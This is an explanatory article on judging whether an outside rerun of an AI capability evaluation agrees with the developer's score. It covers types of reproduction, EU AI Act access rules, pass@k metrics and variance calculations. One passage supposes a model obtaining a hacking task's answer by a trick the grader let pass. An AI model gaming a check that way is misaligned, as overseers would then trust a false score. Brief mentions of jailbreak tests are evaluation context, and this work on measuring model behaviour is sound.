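# Deciding when an outside rerun of an AI evaluation matches the original result

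## What an outside rerun is and what the law says about it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish many of the scores. An outside rerun is a repetition of one of these tests by somebody other than the developer, such as a regulator or a government institute. The second score seldom equals the first exactly, so somebody has to decide whether the two results agree. This is hard because the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on another, and because two teams can mean different things by repeating a test.

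### How an evaluation produces a score

An evaluation consists of tasks. In a test of hacking ability, a task might be to find a secret string of characters on a small practice server. The model can only take in and put out text, so a piece of software called the harness runs the test. In each attempt at a task, the harness gives the model its instructions, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the server's output, and stops when the model submits an answer or reaches its limit on time or text. The harness then scores the attempt, here by comparing the model's answer with the true string, and keeps a transcript of the whole exchange. A run is one pass through all the tasks.

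Suppose that a developer has 40 such tasks, lets its model make one attempt at each, and counts 24 solved. It reports a score of 24/40, or 60%. (Had it allowed ten attempts per task and counted any success, it would probably have reported a higher number for the same model.)

Scoring often takes more than comparing two strings. If the answer is a plan or an essay, a grader has to judge it against a list of criteria, and the grader is now frequently another language model. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* as guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* uses the term "evaluation protocol" for everything the tester has to decide: which tasks to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score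 its outputs. It also separates generating outputs from scoring them, which matters a good deal for reruns.

Generating outputs includes elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. A model with a clumsy prompt, no tools and a tight limit on text will fail at tasks it could solve under better conditions. So a score always depends on the model, the harness and the effort put into elicitation, even when the developer reports it as a fact about the model alone.

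A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, names four risks that every signatory must look into: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers tie the results of these evaluations to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. If two results fall on opposite sides of a threshold, the choice between them can determine whether the developer needs expensive protections. A disagreement over a translation benchmark, for example, wouldn't have that consequence.

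### Four things that go by the name of reproduction

An outside body can redo varying amounts of the work. Suppose it gets 18 solved tasks where the developer got 24. How to interpret the 18 depends on which of four things the outside body did.

The outside body may only have rescored the stored transcripts, without running the model again. It reads the developer's 40 transcripts and judges again which of them contain a solution. If it counts 18, then at least six transcripts got a different verdict, and anyone with access can pull those out and read them. Chance variation in the model's performance can't explain the gap, because both scores come from the same transcripts. The cause might be a bug in the developer's scoring code, a criterion that two graders understood differently, or a few transcripts in which the model got hold of the string by a trick that the developer let pass. If a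 language model did the grading, some randomness remains, because it may grade the same transcript differently the second time. The International Network advises testers to keep criteria and graders the same whenever they compare results. Rescoring with new criteria can usefully check whether the old criteria were good, but it doesn't check whether the developer applied them correctly.

Running the developer's own harness again is a bigger job. The outside body uses the same software and tasks but has the model make 40 new attempts. Models pick their words partly at random, so the model may fail a task in September that it solved in June. A result of 18 could come from chance alone, from a slow connection that makes the model run out of time on long tasks, or from a change in the model, if the developer has since updated it or has given the outside body a version with stronger refusals. The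 rerun will not reveal a mistake in the harness itself. If the software wrongly marks certain failures as successes, it will do so in both runs, and the two parties will agree on a wrong number.

An outside body that can't get the developer's software, or doesn't trust it, may write its own harness for the same tasks, working from the test's documentation. The earlier explanations for a lower score all still apply, but another major possibility is that the documentation left something out. A developer might not mention that it told the model to check its work before submitting, or that the harness restarted an attempt when the server crashed. The score of 18 may then be due to the second harness. On the other hand, if two separately written harnesses give the same score, a bug in either is a much less likely explanation of the result.

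Finally, the outside body may test the same capability on new tasks. It might write 40 hacking problems of its own and find that the model solves 18. Both results can be correct, because the new problems may be harder, or the original ones may have been in the model's training data, in which case the 60% partly measured memory. The lower score may well show that the developer's conclusion was too broad, but it doesn't show that the developer miscounted. A regulator ultimately cares about whether the model could help with a real attack. New tasks are arguably the most informative of the four on that question, because no real target will be among the developer's 40 problems.

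The more of the evaluation the outside body redoes, the more a matching result supports the original score and the less a mismatch proves about it. Rescoring can show fairly directly that the developer made an error, but finding no error reveals little about the model. A similar score on new tasks would strongly support the developer's claim, while a different score could have several causes.

An outside body testing for a dangerous capability usually wants to know both whether its result matches the developer's and what the model is capable of. The International Network says that, when generating outputs, a tester should hold prompts and settings constant if the aim is comparison, but adapt them until the model performs at its best if the aim is to measure capability. One run can't do both, because once the outside body improves the prompt, it is no longer repeating the developer's test.

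### The EU's power to test a model

In the European Union an outside test can be compulsory. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and heavier duties on providers whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. Under *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting the board of member states. It may do so to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can request access to the model through APIs (the interfaces software uses to communicate with a model) or other technical means, including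 source code. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq.

The terms of access are in Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and they are generous. The Commission's decision has to specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. Access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), to the infrastructure that hosts it, and to everything that the provider's own employees can reach. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially impede[s] an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission may require it to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. The Commission may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency and throughput. That last provision looks like a technicality,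 but it deals with the slow connection that can make a model run out of time. (The same regulation covers interim measures and the provider's right to reply to preliminary findings.)

These provisions concern access to the model, but a faithful rerun also needs the tasks, the harness, the settings and ideally the transcripts. Neither Article 92 nor Article 2 lists those. One could argue that "source code" includes the harness, though the term appears in a sentence about access to the model. The Office has other ways to seek this material. Article 92 allows it to open a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal testing before it requests access. Mondaq describes Article 91 as a power to demand documentation and any further information necessary to show compliance, which would plausibly include a harness. With access to the model alone, the Office could still test the capability on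 its own tasks, but it couldn't rerun the developer's harness.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Its Appendix 3 requires signatories to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three components: internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair proxy for behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. The glossary defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. This is close to rerunning the developer's own harness. A test on new tasks would instead give evidence about external validity.

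Under this definition, a provider can show reproducibility in several ways, including a successful reproduction by an independent third party, the release of enough evaluation data, code, documentation and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, and the use of public APIs and technical standards. A provider may therefore be able to satisfy the requirement without anyone obtaining the same number twice. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with results, ready for the Office on request. A description is enough to rebuild a test from, but the rebuilt test may lack details that the description omits.

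The Code also requires a signatory to engage independent external evaluators to test its model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the signatory searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The signatory must give them adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations where appropriate, along with past evaluation results and a computing budget that allows for repeat runs. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum period for most such work. It doesn't require these evaluators to repeat the provider's tests, so their work may not include a rerun of the original evaluation.

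Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission and the AI Board accept the Code as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Providers that have not signed have to show compliance by other means.

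The AI Office has begun to use its powers, starting with information requests. The first went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right for the first requests, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them. One subject of the requests was how providers use external experts to test their models. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

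### No number for "consistent"

A rule for deciding whether two scores agree needs a tolerance, the largest true difference between original and rerun that will still count as a match. The tester should set it before the rerun, because afterwards it is too easy to choose one that gives the answer somebody wants. Neither Article 92 nor Article 2 of the implementing regulation sets a tolerance. Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice calls for reproducibility and the glossary calls for "consistent" results, but neither specifies how far apart two results can be and still count as consistent. The glossary mentions large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power as ways of showing internal validity, but gives no figures for them.

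The closest thing to a tolerance is in Appendix 2.2. A provider may skip some of the Code's requirements if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". Again, the Code doesn't give a number for this margin. The comparison is also between two models, whereas a rerun compares two measurements of what should be the same model.

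Guidance from elsewhere doesn't settle the matter either. The International Network expressly excludes from its guidance the interpretation of results and most evaluations of AI agents, including many of the hacking tests where reruns would matter most. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March; no final version seems to have followed so far. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, but its practices are voluntary, so any figure in it would not be binding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for the reproducibility of AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that companies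 had received, together with the information requests, guidelines on how external evaluation should work, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reported. Those guidelines could include a tolerance, though nothing in her remarks suggests it.

For now, whoever judges a rerun has to choose the tolerance and defend it. For example, the developer counted 24 of 40 tasks solved, a score of 60%. An outside body obtains the same tasks, lets the model attempt each one once, and counts 18 solved, a score of 45%. The gap is 15 percentage points, or six tasks. The outside body could call the result a match if the evidence shows that the true difference lies within the tolerance, a discrepancy if the evidence shows that it lies outside, or inconclusive if the evidence shows neither.

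## Comparing scores that count attempts differently

In the example of 24 and 18 solved tasks, both parties gave the model one attempt per task. Developers often count differently when they test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose the developer had instead allowed ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Its 60% and the outside body's 45% would then measure different things, so the 15-point gap would not be evidence of a disagreement. A model that solves 45% of tasks on the first try will often solve more than 60% within ten, so the outside body may even have elicited better performance from the model.

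### What a score can count

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. The share of tasks solved in one run is an estimate of it, and averaging that share over several runs gives a less noisy estimate. A developer that reports the average of three attempts per task is therefore still reporting pass@1.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits hacking fairly well, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and needs only one success. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

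For a company that wants a model to handle its refunds, one failure in ten may be too many. For such cases, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. It is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For one task this is p^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 50%, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) is 99.9%, while pass^10 is 0.1%. Some safety tests also require the model to succeed every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's description of the model's tests and safeguards, includes a test of jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help across all n attacks.

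In majority voting, the tester collects k answers to the same question, takes the most common one and scores only that. This is possible for multiple-choice questions and others with short answers, but it makes little sense when the model's output is a long series of commands. Voting exaggerates the model's tendencies. With two possible answers and three votes, a per-attempt success rate of 60% becomes 65%, and a rate of 40% becomes 35%. Two testers with these rates would be 20 points apart on single attempts and 30 points apart on votes.

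### Values of k in recent system cards

OpenAI uses different values of k, even within a single card. The table draws on the Astra card and OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6.

| Evaluation | Model | How the score counts attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag (hacking puzzles) | GPT-5.2 | pass@12, from 16 attempts per puzzle |
| Cyber Range (attacks on a simulated network) | GPT-5.2 | a scenario passes with one success in 16 attempts |
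| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | GPT-5.2 | pass@1 |
| CVE-Bench | GPT-5.6 | pass@1, averaged over three attempts |
| ExploitBench (attacks on a JavaScript engine) | GPT-5.6 | partial credit, pooled over five attempts |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | the same, but full credit if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a compiled program does) | GPT-6 Astra | pass@1 and pass@4 |

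OpenAI says it uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench to measure how consistently the model finds fairly simple flaws, because an attacker who needs many tries pays more and is easier to detect. Anthropic has also reported pass@1 on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, using 30 attempts per challenge for Claude Opus 4.6 and ten for Claude Mythos Preview. The capability tests in the Astra card don't use majority voting.

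A score can be ambiguous even when k is stated. For the GPT-5.2 puzzles, OpenAI describes its score as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is an attempt. If the testers picked the 12 most successful of the 16 attempts, one success among the 16 was enough, and the score was really pass@16. For a puzzle that the model solves 10% of the time, pass@12 is 72% and pass@16 is 81%. An outside body that chose the wrong reading could therefore report a gap of nearly ten points even if the model performed the same.

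The wording for SRE-Bench is also ambiguous. OpenAI presumably counted a task as solved if any of the four attempts solved it, but "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials" could also mean the score of the best of four whole runs. The second reading is implausible because Astra solved 88.0% of the 262 tasks on the first attempt, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of the release, and chance is unlikely to raise a whole run's score from there to the reported 99.2%.

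OpenAI reports a score of 96.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its newer set of 63 Capture the Flag puzzles, but doesn't state k in the text. Solving 61 of the 63 would give 96.8%, so the figure is probably an average over several attempts, or else it excludes some puzzles.

Both ExploitBench rows use five attempts per task, but their scoring rules differ. Under the earlier rule, the score was the share of 16 intermediate steps that the model had shown in any of its attempts. Under the later rule, a model that achieves arbitrary code execution (making the target run any code the attacker likes) once gets credit for all 16. OpenAI acknowledges that its updates to the scoring and infrastructure raised scores slightly. Anyone rerunning the GPT-5.6 test with the newer rule would get a higher score even if the transcripts were identical.

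Outside testers also choose how to count attempts. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of the ten at least once, with an average of 27%. Reporting both numbers is good practice, but readers can't interpret the "at least once" figures without knowing how many attempts Irregular made, which OpenAI's summary omits.

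### Estimating pass@k from counts

A tester who made exactly k attempts per task can simply count the tasks with at least one success. Usually it is better to make more than k attempts and use all of them. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to do this. For one task with c successes in m attempts, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

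where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The tester works this out for each task and then averages over the tasks.

If a task has two successes in five attempts and k is 2, the five attempts form ten pairs. Three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where c is the number of successes and m is the number of attempts. Only one pair contains two successes, so pass^2 is 1/10, or 10%.

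Putting the observed rate of 40% straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 64% instead of 70%. This shortcut in effect allows the same attempt to appear twice in a pair, so it counts a failure paired with itself. Chen and colleagues found that it consistently underestimates pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the same kind of shortcut overestimates pass^k, which measures how often the model succeeds every time.

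*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, and uses the shortcut to calculate pass^20. A task with 19 successes then contributes 0.95^20, or 36%, but would contribute nothing under the unbiased formula. The paper reports 17.6% for the model Kimi-K3. An outside body that counted only the tasks with 20 successes would report a lower figure from the same transcripts, even though neither party had miscounted.

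Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also requires that earlier attempts leave external state unchanged for later ones. If the second attempt at a hacking task leaves a cracked password on the practice server and the third attempt finds it, the count of successes no longer reflects what the model can do from a fresh start. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a cruder error, which is to set m to the number of test cases that a single piece of code has to pass. Those test cases all check one attempt, so the result has nothing to do with retrying.

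### How pass@k distorts differences

Suppose the model's per-attempt success rate on every task is half as high in the rerun as in the original. If the rate falls from 50% to 25%, pass@10 falls only from 99.9% to 94.4%. If it falls from 10% to 5%, pass@10 falls from 65% to 40%. Judged by pass@10, the first drop looks like a small difference and the second like a serious failure to reproduce the result, even though the per-attempt rate halved in both cases.

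Pass@k cannot exceed 100%, so once a model nearly always succeeds at least once in ten attempts, further improvement barely raises its pass@10. But when the per-attempt success rate is near zero, ten attempts give nearly ten times the chance of success that one does, so pass@10 magnifies small changes in that rate. A drop of about five points in pass@10 can therefore mean that the per-attempt rate has halved from 50% to 25%, or that it has slipped from 5% to 4.2%.

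Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on the Thinkingbox tasks. In the banking scenario, for example, its average success rate on single attempts rose from 48% to 62%. Over the whole set of tasks, the improvement was clear at pass@1 but no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and at pass@20 the two versions scored almost the same. Someone who saw only the pass@20 scores would have concluded that the training had no effect.

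Pass@k may still be the right measure of danger. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed may not care whether the model succeeds on half of its attempts or a quarter. But two setups can have nearly the same pass@10 even when the model succeeds far less often per attempt in one of them, and an outside body checking a developer's work would want to know about that difference.

### Why an average can't be converted

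If the developer reports pass@10 and the outside body has only an average pass@1 over many tasks, the outside body can't use the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to convert its score to pass@10. The formula applies to a single task, so using it requires the success rate p for each task.

An average success rate of 10% over 40 tasks is compatible with any pass@10 from 10% to 65%. If every task has a 10% rate, pass@10 is 65%. If half the tasks have a 20% rate and the model can never solve the other half, pass@10 is 89% on the first half and zero on the second, or 45% overall. If the model always solves four tasks and never solves the other 36, pass@10 is 10%, because retrying never helps. For any given average, pass@10 is highest when every task has the same rate, because each additional point of success rate on a task adds less to pass@10 than the one before.

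Problems in real evaluations tend to vary in difficulty, so converting pass@1 to pass@k as if every problem had the same success rate usually gives a figure that is much too high. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If its success rate were the same on every problem, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%, but the actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. Some problems were easy for this agent and many were almost impossible. On SRE-Bench, noze lists a pass@1 of 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would convert to a pass@4 of 96%, but OpenAI reports 68.7%.

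A factor that converts one metric to another for one model will not work for another model. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports a pass@1 of 29% for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on the same audit tasks, but GLM-5.2 solves 16% of the tasks on all eight attempts and Kimi K3 solves almost none. To convert between metrics, a tester needs the number of successes on each task.

### How noisy pass@10 is

Even when the original and the rerun both use pass@10, the number of attempts used to calculate it matters. Suppose the model solves each of 40 tasks 10% of the time and nothing changes between the two runs. Ten attempts per task give only one group of ten, which has a 65% chance of containing a success. The variance for one task is therefore 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.227. The difference between two averages over 40 tasks has a variance of 2 × 0.227 / 40, so its standard error is 10.7 points. The range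 that covers 95% of cases is 1.96 times that, or about ±21 points.

With 50 attempts per task, pass@10 can be averaged over many overlapping groups of ten, and the exact variance formula in Milletarì and Kundu gives ±7.5 points. A common approximation, the delta method, multiplies the noise in the per-attempt rate by the slope of the pass@10 curve. It gives ±7.2 points here, which is close enough, but with ten attempts per task it gives ±16 instead of ±21, so it is unsuitable when the number of attempts (m) is close to the group size (k).

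The large swings in pass@10 at low success rates don't make a real change easier to detect. If the success rate halves from 10% to 5%, pass@10 falls by 25 points against noise of about ±21. On the same 400 attempts, pass@1 falls by 5 points against noise of about ±4. Using pass@10 instead of pass@1 therefore increases the signal and the noise by similar factors, and pass@1 detects the change slightly better after accounting for the lower noise at a 5% rate.

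The noise also depends on how success rates vary across tasks. If half the tasks have a 20% success rate and half have zero, the range for ten attempts shrinks from ±21 points to about ±10, because the impossible tasks always fail and so add no noise. But a tester can't reliably tell from the results how the rates vary, because a task with a true rate of 10% fails all ten attempts 35% of the time and then looks the same as an impossible one.

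### What to request, and what to do without it

The outside body should ask for the number of attempts and successes on every task, the k behind the published score, and the selection rule. The rule should state which attempts counted, how crashed or timed-out attempts were handled, and whether the developer chose the reported score from several runs or settings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a minimal record for each attempt that includes the versions used, the budget, how the attempt ended and the harness configuration, which would answer most follow-up questions. The counts for 40 tasks fit in a 40-row table. They contain nothing about how to carry out an attack, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them.

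With the counts, the outside body can compute any metric for both sides, as long as k is no larger than the smaller number of attempts per task. If the developer made 16 attempts per task and the outside body made five, pass@1 and pass@5 can be computed for both runs, but pass@12 only for the developer's. Pass@1 is better for judging whether the two setups perform alike, since it has no ceiling effect from retries. The published k is still useful for checking whether the developer calculated its headline score correctly, and for comparing the rerun with a capability threshold that uses the same k.

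If only the headline pass@k score is available, the outside body should make at least k attempts at each of the same tasks, preferably several times k, apply the same selection rule, and compare its own pass@k with the original. It should also publish its counts so that the next tester has more than a headline score to compare against. If both scores are close to 100%, their agreement is weak evidence that the two setups perform alike, because halving the success rate per attempt might barely change pass@k.

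If the outside body has the budget for only one attempt per task, it can still detect some discrepancies. A headline pass@k of P implies an average pass@1 between 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k) and P. For a pass@10 of 60%, the range is about 9% to 60%, so a rerun with a pass@1 of 45% is consistent with the original. Only a result clearly outside the range, after allowing for chance, would indicate a discrepancy. If k is unknown, there is no lower limit, and any result below the headline is inconclusive. A pass@1 clearly above the headline would still conflict with it, because retrying can't reduce the chance of at least one success.

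## How far a score moves when nothing has changed

When both parties report pass@1 on the same 40 tasks, the developer's 60% and the outside body's 45% measure the same quantity. Chance alone could still produce a 15-point gap, and how often it would do so depends on the tasks. Under one plausible assumption about them, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and under another, about 22%. The two headline scores aren't enough to tell which assumption is right.

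### Two kinds of chance in one score

A developer that assembles 40 hacking tasks could have assembled a different 40, and some sets would have been easier than others. Given the tasks, the model could also have had a luckier or unluckier run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from an imaginary pool and adds up the two effects. If the model makes one attempt at each of N tasks, the variance of its score (the square of the standard error) is

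(variance of success rates across tasks + average variance within a task) / N

For a task that the model solves with probability p, the variance within the task is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% or 10%, and zero if the model always or never succeeds.

The error bar on a published score usually covers both the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. For 24 solved tasks out of 40, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 7.7 points, and the 95% range is about ±15 points. A developer needs this wide range to make a claim about hacking in general, because the claim covers tasks the developer never tested. But when an outside body reruns the same 40 tasks, the choice of tasks affects both scores equally. If those tasks happen to be easy, they raise both scores by the same amount, and the effect disappears when the outside body subtracts one score from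 the other.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact tasks in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the similar tasks the test could have included. An original run and a rerun on the same tasks both estimate benchmark accuracy. The report's example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, where the simple error bar is much wider than benchmark accuracy requires.

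The usual error bar is therefore the wrong measure for judging a rerun, and it is easy to misuse in two ways. One is to check whether the rerun falls inside the original's 95% range. The developer's range runs from 44.8% to 75.2%, so 45% falls just inside, but this check ignores the chance error in the rerun itself. The other is to combine the standard errors of the two scores, 7.7 and 7.9 points, into a standard error for the difference, √(7.7² + 7.9²), or 11.0 points. That would be correct if the outside body had written 40 new tasks of the same kind. When both runs use the same tasks, the calculation wrongly includes the chance variation from the choice of tasks, and does so twice.

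Miller also describes a correction for tasks that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. On one reading-comprehension test, it tripled the standard error. A same-task rerun doesn't normally need this correction, since both runs contain the same passages. It would need it if something in one run affected a whole group of tasks, such as a server failure that spoiled every task on one practice network.

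### The variance of the difference

Suppose the model's success rate on task i is p_i in both the original evaluation and the rerun. Suppose also that the developer makes m₁ attempts at each task, the outside body makes m₂, and all attempts are independent.

Averaging m independent results divides their variance by m. The developer's average on task i therefore has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i)/m₁, and the outside body's has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i)/m₂. Subtracting one independent quantity from another adds their variances, so the difference on task i has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i)(1/m₁ + 1/m₂). Its expected value is zero, because p_i is the same on both sides. The difference between the two overall scores is the sum of these N task differences divided by N, and dividing by N divides the variance by N². The variance of the difference is therefore

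(1/N²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

and its square root is the standard error.

This is a special case of Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions. When the models differ, some of the variance across questions remains, because the questions that are hard for one model are not always hard for the other. If their success rates were equally spread out and had a correlation of 0.5, half of that variance would remain. An unchanged model has the same success rate on each question both times, so the correlation is 1 and none of the variance remains.

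Extra attempts also reduce variance more when comparing a rerun with the original than when measuring a single score. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Making four attempts per task instead of one halves the variance of a single score, but more attempts can never remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. The variance of the difference between the two scores can go to zero, but only if m₁ and m₂ both grow. If the developer made one attempt per task and won't make more, the outside body can at most halve that variance by adding attempts of its own.

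The formula leaves out errors that many tasks share. A slow network may lower every score on one day, or the two parties may use different language models as graders, and adding tasks won't average out either problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks with language-model graders, finds that only extra graders, not extra tasks, reduce the error from a grader's tendency to score a particular system too high.

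### The 15-point gap under different assumptions

In the running example each party makes one attempt per task, so 1/m₁ + 1/m₂ is 2. Suppose the model has a success rate of 90% on 25 of the tasks and 10% on the other 15, for an average of 60%. Each task contributes 0.09 to the sum, so the variance is 40 × 0.09 × 2 / 40², or 0.0045, and the standard error is 6.7 points. A gap of 15 points is about 2.2 standard errors (a ratio known as z), which is unusual. If instead every success rate is near 50%, each task contributes 0.25 and the standard error is 11.2 points. The same gap then has a z of about 1.3, which is ordinary.

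| Success rates on the 40 tasks | Standard error of the difference | z for a 15-point gap | Chance of a gap of six tasks or more, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 at 90%, 15 at 10% | 6.7 points | 2.2 | 4% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 9.1 points | 1.6 | 13% |
| All at 50% | 11.2 points | 1.3 | 22% |

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers who ran each task five times, describes how two models can have equal accuracy even if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks in each run. The first model would get nearly the same score in a rerun.

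A tester needs at least two attempts at a task to tell these cases apart. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs because a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". With c successes in m attempts, an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p) is (c/m)(1 − c/m) × m/(m − 1), so three successes in four attempts give 0.25. The estimate for any one task is very rough, but the average over 40 tasks is usable. If each party made one attempt per task and they share their task-by-task results, they have two attempts per task between them, which some statistical tests use.

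Without repeats or task-level results, the outside body can at least calculate an upper limit on the noise. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the average variance within a task as μ − μ² − σ², where μ is the average success rate and σ² is the variance of the rates across tasks. Since σ² can't be negative, the noise is greatest when every task has the same rate. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference can't exceed 11.2 points for 40 tasks with one attempt each.

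### What repeated runs have shown

Several groups have run the same evaluation many times, and their results indicate which of these cases is realistic. Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents that paired each of three open-weight models with each of two harnesses. They ran each pair at temperature zero and at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. They ran each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times on 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Although nothing changed between runs of the same configuration, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation of a single run's score, its typical distance from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

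The usual error bar would have overstated this movement. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on one harness. The usual formula gives an error of √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across its ten runs was 1.5 points. For Devstral-2 on the other harness, the figures were 2.2 and 1.1. The measured standard deviation was below the formula's value in all twelve configurations, though in one case only barely (1.8 against 1.9). With ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so any single comparison is weaker evidence than the overall pattern.

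Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs per agent a comparison needs to detect a true difference 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agents don't differ.

| True difference | Lowest noise (0.7 points) | Median noise (1.5 points) | Highest noise (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
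| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

These figures hold for 500 problems but not for smaller tests, because noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 problems becomes 5.3 points on 40 similar ones. The standard error of a difference between two single runs would then be 7.5 points, so a 15-point difference would be 2.0 standard errors. The lowest and highest noise levels in the study would give standard errors of 3.5 and 9.0 points.

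Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how much of the variance in agents' results comes from differences between tasks and how much comes from chance within a task. They tested agents on GAIA, a set of about 160 questions that require reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times. The share of variance from differences between tasks, called the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. The remaining 23% to 70% came from chance within tasks, which a rerun on the same tasks can't cancel.

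If hacking tasks behave similarly, assuming 25 easy and 15 hard tasks is more realistic than assuming that every rate is 50%. The easy-and-hard split has an intraclass correlation of 0.63, which is inside both measured ranges, while equal rates have a correlation of zero. A tester who knows the correlation can multiply the usual standard error of the difference by √(1 − correlation). In the running example, this reduces the standard error from 11.0 points to 9.2 at a correlation of 0.30 and to 5.2 at 0.77.

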